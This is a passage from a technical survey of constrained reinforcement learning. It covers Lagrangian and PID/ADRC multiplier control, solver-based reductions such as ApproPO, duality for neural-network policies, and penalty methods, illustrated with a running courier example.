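Stooke and colleagues show a training run on a Doggo task with a budget of 200 in which cost and λ oscillate throughout, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind. The lag arises because the update rule adds up past violations, a method engineers call integral control. As a result, λ keeps rising while cost is above the budget and peaks only when cost has fallen back to the budget. The penalty is then at its heaviest, so cost keeps falling. λ then declines, but it stays high enough to suppress reward for some time.

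The standard convergence proofs require λ to change much more slowly than the policy, which makes the problem worse. Stooke and colleagues note that the agent may go through many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. Starting from the right multiplier would not prevent this, because as the agent gets better at its task, its incentive to take harmful shortcuts changes, and so does the penalty needed to hold cost at the budget.

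A model with a single policy parameter x shows when the swings die out. Let u(x) = J_c − b be the excess cost. Write dots for change over training time and primes for derivatives with respect to x. If both updates are small enough to treat as continuous, and λ stays above zero, then

ẋ = J_r′ − λu′ and λ̇ = K_I u,

where K_I is the multiplier's step size. Differentiating the equation for ẋ and substituting for λ̇ gives

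ẍ + (λu″ − J_r″) ẋ + K_I u u′ = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The K_I term pulls x back towards the budget, and the bracket acts as friction. Stooke and colleagues take the many-parameter version from Platt and Barr (1988).

In the courier's problem, x is the probability p of taking the short route. Reward is 6 + 4p and excess damage is 0.5p − 0.2. Both are linear in p, so their second derivatives are zero and the equation has no damping. It reduces to p̈ + 0.25K_I (p − 0.4) = 0, and p oscillates around 0.4 indefinitely. A smaller K_I only slows the oscillation.

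### Proportional and derivative terms

The remedy in Stooke and colleagues' paper comes from the PID controller, a standard device in engineering whose output combines a proportional, an integral and a derivative term. They set

λ = K_P u + K_I ∫u dt + K_D u̇.

The proportional term K_P u responds to the current violation at once. Its contribution to λ̇ is K_P u′ẋ, and substituting this into the equation for ẍ gives

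ẍ + (λu″ − J_r″ + K_P (u′)²) ẋ + K_I u u′ = 0.

A square is never negative, so the new term can only add friction. For the courier, the friction becomes 0.25K_P. With K_I = 1 and K_P = 4, p returns to 0.4 as fast as possible without overshooting.

The integral term is still necessary. Holding the courier at p = 0.4 takes a multiplier of 8, but the excess damage there is zero, so the proportional term is also zero. With K_P = 80 and no integral term, p would settle at 0.6, where the excess damage of 0.1 produces a multiplier of 8, and the constraint would stay violated.

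The derivative term K_D u̇ raises λ while cost is rising, even if it is still under budget. For the courier it replaces p̈ with (1 + 0.25K_D) p̈, which adds weight to the spring and no friction. When cost curves upwards, the term also brakes its rise. Stooke and colleagues describe it as predictive but possibly unstable. In practice, programs measure cost in batches and use

λ = max(0, K_P u_k + K_I I_k + K_D max(0, J_c(π_k) − J_c(π_{k−1}))),

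where I_k is the running sum of excess costs, never allowed below zero. The inner maximum means that a rising cost attracts an extra penalty and a falling cost earns no discount.

On the Doggo task, PID control damped the swings and greatly reduced violations. In 2020 Stooke and colleagues reported the best results on Safety Gym up to then. However, *Saute RL* later reported no significant difference between PID control and TRPO-Lagrangian over all its tasks, even after considerable tuning, although PID control had a lower average training cost in the Car Goal experiment (13.72 against 16.65).

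Spoor and colleagues compared a proportional-integral (PI) controller with the ordinary gradient update on four navigation tasks. The table below shows the share of training time the agent spent over the budget of 25 after first meeting it, and the best return the agent achieved within that budget.

| Task | Over budget, gradient | Over budget, PI | Best return, gradient | Best return, PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
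| Circle1 | 44.7% | 17.3% | 46.99 | 47.82 |
| Goal1 | 47.3% | never met budget | 18.76 | never met budget |
| Button1 | 24.4% | 26.6% | 5.23 | 4.17 |
| Push1 | 20.8% | 2.2% | 3.04 | 3.63 |

The controller's λ was smoother on every task, but this reduced violations on only two. Spoor and colleagues conclude that PID control must be tuned for each task. Their test is weak evidence against a well-tuned controller, because they ran only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001. At that setting, an excess cost of 50 adds only 0.005 to λ through the proportional term and 0.005 per update through the integral term, so the integral term needs 200 updates, or four million steps, to raise λ by 1. The gradient update had a step size of 0.035. The controller's slowness probably explains some of the smoothness, and may also be why it never brought Goal1 within budget.

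### Estimating the disturbance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a different controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats everything that moves the cost, apart from the penalty, as one unknown disturbance f, and estimates f as training proceeds. Their model is, in effect,

J̈_c = f − λ.

(The paper prints a plus sign before λ, but its final update follows only from a minus.) Let r be a target for the cost and e = J_c − r the distance from it. If f were known, the multiplier

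λ = f + k_p e + k_d ė − r̈

would cancel the disturbance and leave ë + k_d ė + k_p e = 0, a spring whose stiffness and friction the designer can choose. Since f is unknown, an observer estimates it. The observer compares the actual change in cost with the change that λ alone should have caused, attributes the difference to f, and corrects its estimate at a rate ω. Substituting the estimate gives

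λ = (k_p + ωk_d) e + ωk_p ∫e dt + (k_d + ω) ė − r̈.

If the target r is the budget, this is a PID controller with its three coefficients written differently. The plain integral update also fits the formula, but only when k_d = −ω and k_p = ω², which means negative friction. The method differs from PID in having a moving target and a rule for choosing ω. The target starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the budget, which lets the agent exceed the budget early on by a planned, shrinking amount. The rule comes from a stability analysis that gives a lower bound for ω. The bound depends on how sharply f responds to changes in cost, and the program estimates this sensitivity from recent measurements.

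In tests with PPO on the RacecarGoal task, Zhang and colleagues removed each of these parts in turn. The full method was over budget 33 per cent of the time during training, compared with 65 per cent without the moving target and 54 per cent without the rule for ω. The PID baseline was over budget 79 per cent of the time and the plain multiplier 84 per cent.

Their main comparison used four inner solvers and two tasks. Each entry is the percentage of training in violation.

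| Inner solver | CarPush: plain | CarPush: PID | CarPush: ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain | RacecarGoal: PID | RacecarGoal: ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.5 | 62.4 | 42.2 | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| TRPO | 54.9 | 44.8 | 29.1 | 64.3 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| DDPG | 65.5 | 52.4 | 47.4 | 71.4 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| TD3 | 80.9 | 70.5 | 40.6 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in all eight comparisons, but its gains were usually smaller than the maximums given in the abstract, which are 74 per cent fewer violations and 67 per cent lower average cost. On RacecarGoal it made almost no difference to DDPG and TD3, which learn from stored experience as well as new. Results also varied widely between runs. For PPO on RacecarGoal, the standard deviation was around 20 percentage points with every kind of multiplier.

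Zhang and colleagues call the method robust to its settings because every setting they tried beat the baselines, but the settings still matter a lot. With PPO on RacecarGoal, the violation rate was 20 per cent at k_p = 0.01 and 70 per cent at k_p = 1. The results for fully trained policies are encouraging, although they compare the method only with PID. On a Swimmer task with TRPO, the violation rate was 12 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for PID, and reward was 36.3, compared with 28.7. With PPO, the violation rate was 14 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for PID, and reward was slightly lower.

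### Fixed and learned multipliers

All these controllers are designed to steer λ towards a good value. Spoor and colleagues measured how much that value matters. On the same four navigation tasks, they trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, ten runs each, and plotted final return and cost against λ. They defined λ* as the value at which the cost curve crosses the budget of 25. Both curves were steep. Return fell quickly when λ was above λ*, and cost exceeded the budget when λ was below it.

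The four tasks have different multipliers, even though they share a robot and similar obstacles. In a later version of the study, λ* was 0.8 for Circle1, 2.31 for Goal1, 4.33 for Button1 and 0.73 for Push1. Cutting the budget from 25 to 10 raised these values to 1.07, 4.67, 7.95 and 2.24. The later version also covered four walking robots with speed limits. Raising their budget from 25 to 400 lowered λ* from 1.11 to 0.07 for Hopper, but only from 1.7 to 0.79 for HalfCheetah. The right weight for one task or budget is therefore a poor guide to the right weight for another.

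Reward scale does not fully explain the variation in λ*. Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies λ* by ten, which Spoor and colleagues named as a limitation in the first version of their study. The later version corrected for reward scale, and λ* still varied about sixfold across the four navigation tasks.

Another possible reason for the steepness is that a small change in λ can change the policy greatly when reward and cost trade off at a nearly constant rate. In the courier's problem, the trade-off between reward and damage is a straight line, so the best policy jumps from one extreme to the other as λ passes 8. Spoor and colleagues also found that return and cost were almost linearly related in their navigation tasks.

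In this comparison, a multiplier learned by gradient updates, starting from λ = 0.001 with a budget of 25, matched the best fixed weight on Circle1 and Goal1 and earned a higher return on Button1 and Push1. In theory no policy within budget can beat the optimum, so training with a fixed weight must have fallen short of it on those two tasks. Judging by the learning curves, this may be because λ starts near zero, which lets the agent learn the task before the penalty builds up and forces it back towards the budget. An agent that faces the full penalty from the start is cautious throughout and improves more slowly. The Push1 runs had not fully converged, so the gap there may partly reflect training time.

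The drawback is that the agent does much of its harm while λ is still low. Spoor and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods approach their limit only in the long run, and that users should let training violate the budget and then deploy the best policy found along the way. That is reasonable in a simulator, but on a physical robot the early violations would be real. Even in a simulator, choosing the best of many noisy measurements favours policies that looked safe by chance, so the chosen policy needs a fresh test.

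### Scaling, caps and separate critics

Working implementations need several techniques that the theory does not mention. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used OmniSafe software library, warns that results are sensitive to the initial λ and to its learning rate. The agent may earn little reward if either is too large, and may violate the constraint if either is too small.

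One device divides the objective by 1 + λ. The agent then maximises

(J_r − λJ_c) / (1 + λ).

For a fixed λ, dividing the objective by 1 + λ leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. At λ = 99, the weights are 0.01 and 0.99. Without the division, the cost gradient would be multiplied by 99, and the next policy update could be large enough to undo much of what the network has learned. Zhang and colleagues adopted this rescaling from Stooke and colleagues.

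Many programs also cap λ. Tessler and colleagues include an upper limit in their update, and Spoor and colleagues set one of 100 for their PI controller. A cap prevents a long run of violations from building up a penalty that takes equally long to wear off. If the cap is lower than λ*, though, the agent may be unable to stay within the budget. A courier whose λ could not exceed 7 would take the short route every day. Zhang, Vuong and Ross found that the cap's value hardly affected their algorithm and that removing the cap did little harm.

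RCPO's single critic has to relearn its values whenever λ changes. PPO-Lagrangian avoids this by using separate critics for reward and cost, which matters more when the controller changes λ quickly. However, RCPO needs one fewer network and works with solvers that support only one value estimate.

### One multiplier for every state

A single multiplier gives violations the same weight in every state. If the constraint has to hold separately in each state, each needs its own multiplier, and a continuous environment has infinitely many states. Some researchers therefore train a second neural network that takes a state as input and returns its multiplier. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why such networks oscillate even more than a single λ. Raising the penalty in a dangerous state also raises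 it in similar states that are safe. And once the policy learns to avoid a danger, the network is trained on fewer examples of it and may stop returning the high penalty, although the danger is still there.

Their solution is to train the network by ordinary supervised learning. After each policy update, they use the usual update rule to calculate a new multiplier for each sampled state, then train the network to predict these values. Earlier methods applied the gradient update directly to the network's parameters, which distorts the intended change in each state's multiplier. Their solution also adds a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective, which compensates for the multiplier's delay by taking effect as soon as a violation occurs.

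## Reductions that call any reinforcement learning solver, 2019 to 2026

Deep Lagrangian methods change the multiplier while the policy is still learning, which makes it hard to say how good the final policy will be. A stricter design runs the inner solver to completion on each weighted reward and uses only the policy it returns. Computer scientists call this a reduction, because it replaces a hard problem with repeated calls to a routine for an easier one. Any guarantee for the routine carries over to the constrained problem.

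### A game between two players

The guarantee comes from a zero-sum game, in which one player gains what the other loses. The policy player chooses a policy π to maximise the Lagrangian L(π, λ), and the multiplier player chooses a weight λ between 0 and a cap B to minimise it. In round t, the multiplier player announces λ_t. The policy player then gives its best response, the policy π_t that maximises L(π, λ_t). Finding π_t is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λ_t c, and the solver may fall short of the maximum by up to ε₀.

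The multiplier player has to choose λ_t before seeing π_t. Its regret after T rounds is the difference between its actual total and the total for the best single λ in hindsight:

R_T = Σ L(π_t, λ_t) − min over λ of Σ L(π_t, λ).

A rule is "no-regret" if R_T / T shrinks to zero whatever the other player does. The subgradient update from the 1980s literature is no-regret when λ is clipped to the range from 0 to B. With a suitable step size, its regret is at most BG√T, where G is the largest possible gap between cost and budget in either direction.

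Let π̄ be the mixture that gives each of the T policies equal weight, and λ̄ the average multiplier. Then

D(λ̄) ≤ (1/T) Σ D(λ_t)

≤ (1/T) Σ L(π_t, λ_t) + ε₀

= min over λ of (1/T) Σ L(π_t, λ) + R_T / T + ε₀

= min over λ of L(π̄, λ) + R_T / T + ε₀.

The first line holds because the dual function D is convex, the second because each π_t is nearly a best response, and the third by the definition of regret. The last line holds because a mixture's reward and cost are the averages of its members' rewards and costs.

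Write g for R_T / T + ε₀. The dual function is never below J*, the best reward within budget, so L(π̄, λ) is at least J* − g for every λ the multiplier player could choose. Setting λ = 0 gives J_r(π̄) ≥ J* − g, so the mixture loses at most g in reward. Setting λ = B and using the inequality J_r(π̄) ≤ J* + λ*(J_c(π̄) − b) from the duality proof gives

J_c(π̄) − b ≤ g / (B − λ*),

provided that the cap B is larger than the right multiplier λ*. So the mixture is nearly optimal and nearly within budget, even if neither the policies nor the multipliers ever settle down.

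Le and colleagues, like Miryoosefi and colleagues, take this argument from Freund and Schapire's work on repeated games. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) includes the solver's error in its proof, as the argument here does.

In the courier example, suppose the cap is 12. Cost and budget differ by at most 0.3, so the theory guarantees a g of 0.1 after 1,296 rounds, but five rounds can be enough in practice. In the cycle 6.5, 9.5, 7.5, 10.5, 8.5, the average multiplier is 8.5, where the dual function equals 7.7. The mixture of the five policies earns 7.6 and is exactly on budget. Computing these two values is enough to show that the mixture is within 0.1 of the best, even if the best value is unknown.

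### Learning from recorded data

Le and colleagues play the game with recorded data alone. Their solver is fitted Q iteration, which turns reinforcement learning into a series of regressions. Each record holds a state s, an action a, the reward r, the cost c and the next state s′. Starting from an arbitrary value function Q₀, round k computes a target for every record,

y = r − λc + γ max over a′ of Q_{k−1}(s′, a′),

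and fits a new function Q_k to predict y from s and a. After K rounds the policy takes the action with the highest Q_K in each state.

Fitted Q evaluation, their estimator for a policy's cost, uses the same regressions but replaces the maximum with the action the new policy would take:

y = c + γ Q_{k−1}(s′, π(s′)).

Each budget needs one such evaluation, and the reward needs another. The mixture needs none of its own.

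With several budgets, Le and colleagues update the multipliers by exponentiated gradient, which multiplies weights where the subgradient rule adds to them. If z_i is the estimated excess over budget i, the update is

λ_i ← B λ_i exp(η z_i) / Σ_j λ_j exp(η z_j).

The paper prints a minus sign in the exponent, which would lower the weight on a violated constraint. The weights always add up to B, with a dummy constraint, whose excess is zero, taking any weight not placed on the real ones. For m constraints, the regret bound grows as √(T log m), compared with √(mT) for gradient descent.

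The program stops when the estimated duality gap, an upper value minus a lower value, is at most a tolerance ω. The upper value is the dual function at the average multiplier, which takes a second call to the solver. The lower value is the minimum of L(π̄, λ) over the allowed multipliers λ. It equals the mixture's reward if the mixture is within every budget, and otherwise that reward minus B times the largest excess.

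The theory guarantees that the algorithm stops within 16B²G² log(m + 1) / ω² rounds. With the settings of the navigation test below (m = 1 constraint, B = 30 and G = 1) and a tolerance ω of 0.1, this limit is about a million rounds, with a step size η of 0.0008. The experiment used η = 50, and the estimated gap still fell quickly and steadily.

That test used an 8 × 8 grid called FrozenLake, in which an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a hole. The data were 5,000 episodes from a deliberately poor policy. The budget was a 0.1 chance of falling into a hole, about three quarters of the recorded policy's rate. The learned mixture stayed within budget throughout and eventually did as well on the main objective as an agent trained in the live environment with no constraint. But the two aims hardly conflict here, since an agent that falls into a hole never reaches the goal,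 so the test is better evidence about learning from records than about finding a multiplier.

The second test, a simulated racing car, is more demanding. The agent sees an image of 96 × 96 pixels and chooses from 12 combinations of steering, accelerator and brake. It earns a reward for each new section of track and loses a little for every time step. Two constraints limit how often it brakes and how far it strays from the centre of the lane, each to about 75 per cent of the level of an agent trained without constraints. The data held about 94,000 transitions from some 1,500 episodes. The mixture broke the braking limit for several rounds, then met both limits and drove about as well as the unconstrained agent.

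Le and colleagues also tried a grid of fixed weights on the car task. Only about 10 per cent of the policies from fitted Q iteration met both budgets, and none of those from least-squares policy iteration, an older solver, did. Fitted Q evaluation estimated costs far more accurately on this task than a standard estimator that reweights recorded episodes by how likely the new policy was to produce them. The standard estimator usually gave a cost of zero, because a deterministic policy almost never repeats hundreds of recorded actions exactly.

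The full guarantee bounds the lost reward by ω plus a term that multiplies the regression error by (4 + B)γ / (1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.99 and B = 30, that factor is about 34 million. The term also grows with a coefficient for how far the new policy can stray from the recorded states, and if the records miss important states, learning can take exponentially many samples. By the program's estimates, the excess over each budget is at most 2(V + ω) / B, where V is the largest possible total reward. Raising the cap B therefore tightens this bound but loosens the bound on lost reward.

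### Aiming at any convex set

A designer might have a requirement that is not an upper limit on any single cost, such as that the agent visit all parts of a building about equally often. Miryoosefi and colleagues handle such requirements with ApproPO (approachability-based policy optimisation). The agent records a vector of measurements z at every step, and z̄(π) is the expected discounted total of these vectors under policy π. The task is to find a mixture of policies whose z̄ lies in a convex target set 𝒞. If no such mixture exists, the algorithm tries to bring z̄ as close to 𝒞 as it can.

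Minimising a distance looks unlike maximising a reward, but for some sets the distance is itself a maximum over weights. Suppose 𝒞 is a convex cone, meaning that adding its points or stretching them by a non-negative factor never leaves it. Then

dist(x, 𝒞) = max of λ · x over directions λ of length at most 1 with λ · y ≤ 0 for every y in 𝒞.

With two costs, each with its budget subtracted, 𝒞 is the set where neither is positive. A policy that exceeds the first budget by 3 and the second by 4 is at distance 5 from 𝒞. The formula permits only directions with no negative entries. The best is (0.6, 0.8), which gives the same distance, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. This direction points from the nearest acceptable outcome to the actual one.

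The multiplier player now chooses a direction λ to make λ · z̄ large, and the policy player tries to make it small. For a fixed λ, the policy player's problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with reward −λ · z. After each round, the algorithm adds ηz̄ to λ, subtracts the point of 𝒞 nearest to the result, and scales the difference down to length 1 if it is longer than that. For a bounded convex set that is not a cone, ApproPO adds a constant coordinate κ to every measurement and uses the cone through the enlarged set. A larger κ distorts distances less but slows convergence.

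If every measurement vector has length at most M and the estimates of z̄ are off by at most ε₁, then

dist(z̄(π̄), 𝒞) ≤ smallest possible distance + (M / (1 − γ) + ε₁) / √T + ε₀ + 2ε₁.

The 1/√T term falls slowly as the rounds go on. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, it takes a million rounds to fall to about 0.1. More rounds don't reduce the remaining ε₀ + 2ε₁, which only a better solver or more careful measurement can lower.

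ApproPO finds acceptable policies but does not maximise reward. To do that, a designer adds the requirement that reward be at least v and searches for the highest v that some mixture can meet. For the courier, a binary search between 6 and 10 finds 8 impossible, 7 and 7.5 possible, and 7.75 impossible, converging on 7.6. Each test is a little easier than a full optimisation because the solver need not find the best policy for −λ · z. Any policy with a non-negative return will do, and if none exists, the target cannot be met. In practice, the algorithm declares a target infeasible when the solver has run for too long without success, so a weak solver can make the search rule out a reward that is achievable.

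Training takes most of the running time, and ApproPO saves some of this time by storing every policy with its measured z̄. For a new direction λ, it can compute each stored policy's return as −λ · z̄ without running more episodes. If one is good enough, ApproPO reuses it and skips the solver. Otherwise, it starts training from the best one. The stored measurements also stay valid throughout the binary search, because changing v changes only the target.

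The experiment used a small version of the Mars rover grid from the RCPO study, with a limit of 0.2 on the discounted probability of hitting a rock. One action in twenty was replaced by a random one. ApproPO and RCPO used the same actor-critic solver, each with a tuned outer learning rate. On average over 25 runs, ApproPO met the limit after about 8,000 environment steps, with a reward and sample count similar to RCPO's. ApproPO could also spread its visits almost evenly over one half of the grid, a third requirement that RCPO cannot express.

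However, RCPO was maximising reward, while ApproPO only had to reach a threshold of −0.17, which Miryoosefi and colleagues set just below RCPO's final result. The comparison therefore omits the binary search that ApproPO would have needed to find the threshold itself.

### Fewer policies and fewer episodes

A mixture of a thousand neural networks is awkward to store, and most of them are unnecessary. Once the loop has measured its policies, a small linear programme can choose new weights w_i for them:

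maximise Σ w_i J_r(π_i), subject to Σ w_i J_c(π_i) ≤ b, Σ w_i = 1 and w_i ≥ 0.

With L budgets, some optimal solution of the linear programme lies at a corner with at most L + 1 positive weights, so the courier, who has one budget, never needs more than two policies. Recomputing the weights can also speed up convergence. In the courier's run from λ = 0.5, the solver returns the short route three times and then the long one. After these four rounds, the equal-weight mixture has an expected damage of 0.375, well over the budget of 0.2, but the linear programme already finds the optimal weights, 0.4 for the short route and 0.6 for the long one. Noisy measurements can cause it to choose the wrong weights, though. Cai and co-authors developed a reduction with sparse mixtures in 2021.

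Repeated exploration is a bigger source of inefficiency, because a solver that starts afresh for every λ must relearn how the environment works even though only the reward has changed. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) separates exploration from planning. The agent first explores without looking at rewards or costs, and gathers enough data to plan well for any weighted combination of them. The outer loop then computes every policy from these data. It runs each policy for just one episode to measure its costs, which is enough because the noise in these measurements averages out over the rounds.

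For a problem with S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and d measured quantities, reaching an error of at most ε takes on the order of min(d, S) H⁴SA / ε² episodes. This is within a factor of H of the best earlier result, and constraints add very little to the exploration needed. Even so, ignoring constants and logarithms, a problem with 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and 2 measurements would take 800 million episodes for an error of 0.1. Miryoosefi and Jin also cover large problems in which the rewards and transitions are linear in known features, but neither result applies to a neural network that learns its own features.

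### Curved objectives and very many constraints

The same loop can maximise objectives that are not sums of rewards. Let f(x) be a concave function of the occupancy measure x, such as how evenly the agent's visits are spread. Mutný, Janik and Krause (2022) describe a method for this in *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains*, and credit it to Hazan and colleagues (2019) and Zahavy and colleagues (2021). (They minimise a convex function, which is the same problem with the sign changed.) Each round takes the gradient of f at the current mixture's occupancy measure, uses it as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and adds the resulting policy to the mixture.

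If f is the entropy −Σ x log x, which is highest when all state-action pairs are visited equally often, the reward for a state and action is −log x − 1. Rarely visited pairs therefore earn a higher reward, which falls as the mixture starts to include them. If f is linear, the gradient never changes and one solve is enough. ApproPO follows the same pattern. Outside the target set, the gradient of the distance is the direction λ, and the reward −λ · z encourages the agent to move against it.

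Mutný and colleagues use the method to plan surveys, for example of where a species lives. They find that policies drawn independently from a fixed mixture may visit the same places repeatedly and miss others. They therefore choose each new policy based on the paths the agent has already taken, which brings the actual visits closer to the ideal distribution in fewer episodes.

Eaton and colleagues extend the game to problems with more constraints than a program can list. Each state has features that describe the people it serves, and every demographic group must receive a minimum total reward, which is a budget constraint with the signs flipped. Twenty yes-or-no attributes combine into about a million groups, so keeping a multiplier for each would be impractical. Instead, the multiplier player calls an optimisation routine to find the worst-off group and puts all its weight on that group.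 To keep regret low, it adds random noise to the running totals before each search, a technique called follow the perturbed leader.

In problems with a table of states, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but the bound also contains the sixth power of the number of states. A second algorithm removes that dependence for groups with a suitable structure, including all combinations of attributes. A third handles any groups using fictitious play, in which each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. It converges in the limit, but exponentially slowly in the worst case.

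Eaton and colleagues tested fictitious play on a small network where the most connected nodes give the highest reward. An agent that only maximises reward goes to one of those nodes and stays there. With a floor of 0.04 on every group's average reward per step, the mixture met this floor for all groups after a few rounds. The test had only three groups, and the best responses came from value iteration, which solves small known problems almost exactly. It therefore shows that the loop works with a nearly perfect solver, but only the theory covers the case of very many groups.

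### When the solver falls short

All these guarantees depend on ε₀ being small. Because the proof averages the solver's errors over the rounds, an occasional failure does little damage. A solver that repeatedly fails to find the same kind of policy does much more damage, and the stopping test may not reveal it.

If the courier's solver never finds the long route, every round is 0.3 over budget, so λ climbs to its cap of 12 and stays there. The mixture's lower value is then 10 − 0.3 × 12 = 6.4. The program computes the upper value with the same solver, which again returns the short route, so this value also approaches 6.4 as λ̄ approaches 12. The estimated gap disappears and the test passes, although the true dual function at 12 is 8.4. The measured damage of 0.5 does show that the mixture is over budget, but the program cannot distinguish this solver failure from a budget that no policy can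 meet.

If the solver never finds the short route, every round is under budget, λ falls to 0, and both values approach 6. The courier gets a safe policy and an estimated gap of zero, and the output doesn't show that 7.6 was possible. A solver can miss a policy this way if it explores too little or settles in a local optimum, and deep reinforcement learning is prone to both. A small estimated gap is therefore evidence about the outer loop but little evidence about the solver. Running a different solver at the same λ̄ is a partial check, because any higher value it finds exposes an error.

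The assumption can fail in deep learning. For instance, Spoor and colleagues' runs with fixed multipliers fell short of the best reward within budget on two of four navigation tasks. Starting each solve from an earlier policy, as ApproPO does, may help if that policy has already learned the task. It may also carry over flawed behavior, as RCPO's poor result on the walking robot Walker2d suggests.

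### Duality for neural-network policies

Papers often cite a theorem from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain and colleagues, 2019) as a reason to expect the approach to work in deep reinforcement learning. The theorem states that the duality gap is zero under Slater's condition, even though expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this that constrained learning is fundamentally no harder than ordinary learning, apart from the relatively simple task of finding the multipliers.

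The proof uses the perturbation function, which gives the best attainable reward for each budget. For the courier it is 6 + 8b for budgets b up to 0.5 and 10 after that. The multiplier λ* is the slope at the courier's budget of 0.2, so the best reward rises by 8 per unit of extra budget there. If the perturbation function is concave and Slater's condition holds, there is no duality gap. Allowing every randomised policy makes the function concave. If the courier may use only deterministic policies, the function jumps from 6 to 10 at b = 0.5. The minimum of the dual function is still 7.6, but the best policy within the budget of 0.2 earns 6, so the gap is 1.6.

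A network of fixed size also represents only some policies. Suppose that for every policy there is a setting of the network that changes expected reward and expected cost by at most δ. At any λ, restricting the policy player to the network can then lower the dual function by at most (1 + λ)δ. It can never raise it. So if λ_θ is the multiplier at which the network's own dual function is lowest, that lowest value lies between

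J* − (1 + λ_θ)δ and J*.

A flexible network therefore gives nearly the right dual value, with a larger error when the multiplier is large. But if the network's action probabilities are off by a total of ε in each state, and rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, the standard bound on δ is ε / (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, even an ε of 0.01 gives a bound of 100, which is the highest possible return.

More importantly, the dual function assumes the best setting of the network's weights, which training may not find. A network that could represent the courier's long route has a small δ even if gradient descent never finds the weights for it. The correct dual value also doesn't produce a policy, because the courier's routes still tie at λ*. Mixing networks fixes this only if the solver can supply the right ones.

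Limited observations cause a similar error. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, study an agent that cannot see the full state and chooses actions from its last l actions and l + 1 observations. Their method is primal-dual and does not call a black-box solver, but the analysis shows how an error in the model affects a budget. If the influence of older observations on the agent's beliefs fades by a factor of 1 − κ per step, forgetting them changes expected reward and cost by at most

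δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)².

A policy that meets the budget in the simplified model may therefore exceed the real one by δ(l). Lowering the model's budget by δ(l) prevents this, at some cost in reward. If the safest policy is ξ under the real budget, the bound on the lost reward is

δ(l) + 2δ(l) / ((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ(l))),

so the loss can be large when no policy is comfortably within budget. With κ = 0.5, γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and l = 10, δ(l) is about 0.2, but the bound on lost reward is 6.6 out of a possible 10. Doubling l to 20 brings the bound down to 0.004. The price is a much larger problem: with 4 actions and 5 possible observations, there are already over 50 trillion histories of length 10.

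## Penalties, barriers and augmented Lagrangians, 2019 to 2026

With a weight of 8 on damage, the courier's two routes tie, so a solver need not return the random policy that causes exactly the permitted damage. The tie arises because a weighted reward subtracts the same amount for each unit of damage, however much the policy causes. If the penalty per unit rises once the policy exceeds its damage budget, or as it nears that budget, the tie disappears, and a single unconstrained problem can have the right random policy as its only solution.

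Such penalties are much older than deep reinforcement learning. Powell published an early form of the augmented Lagrangian method for general optimisation in 1969. In 2012 Di Castro, Tamar and Mannor used a penalty to train policies whose returns must not vary too much.

### Why no fixed reward can express the penalty

Let v = J_c(π) − b be the policy's excess cost, which is negative when the policy is within budget. A penalty method maximises

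J_r(π) − φ(v),

where φ is a function that grows with v. The simplest choice is the quadratic penalty φ(v) = (κ/2) max(0, v)², with κ setting its strength.

No fixed reward per step can reproduce this objective, because such a reward gives a return that is linear in the occupancy measure and the objective is not linear. The courier's short route exceeds the budget by 0.3 and incurs a quadratic penalty of 0.045κ, while the long route incurs none. If the penalty were linear, taking the short route two times in five would incur a penalty of 0.018κ. The true penalty is zero because this mixture exactly meets the budget on average.

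The gradient of the objective is more convenient. By the chain rule it equals

∇J_r(π) − φ′(v) ∇J_c(π),

which is the ordinary policy gradient for the weighted reward r − λc with λ = φ′(v). So the program measures the current cost, calculates a weight from it, takes a small step on the weighted reward, and measures again. The weight depends on the present violation, whereas a multiplier adds up past ones.

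This restricts the choice of inner solver. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which requires the reward to stay fixed while the policy changes. Policy gradient methods such as PPO can recalculate the weight before each update. When φ is convex, the penalised objective is concave in the occupancy measure, so a solver that needs a fixed reward can still be used inside the loop that Mutný and colleagues use for curved objectives, though this again produces a mixture policy.

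### Four penalties for one courier

The courier's expected reward is 7.6 + 8v, where v = 0.5p − 0.2 is the excess damage, so each extra unit of damage adds 8 to the reward. The best policy under a smooth penalty φ is therefore the one where the slope φ′(v) is also 8, unless that point lies outside the possible range of v, from −0.2 to 0.3.

| Penalty | φ(v) | Weight on cost | Where the courier ends up |
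|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | (κ/2) max(0, v)² | κ max(0, v) | 8/κ over budget |
| ReLU | κ max(0, v) | 0 within budget, κ above it | On budget, if κ is above 8 |
| Log barrier | −t log(−v) | t / (−v) | t/8 under budget |
| Augmented Lagrangian | [max(0, λ + βv)² − λ²] / (2β) | max(0, λ + βv) | On budget, once λ is 8 |

The quadratic penalty always leaves some violation, because its weight is zero when damage equals the budget, and keeping the courier at the budget requires a weight of 8. With κ = 80 the excess damage is 0.1, and reducing it to 0.01 requires κ = 800. A proportional controller without an integral term leaves a steady error for the same reason.

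### Exact penalties and P3O

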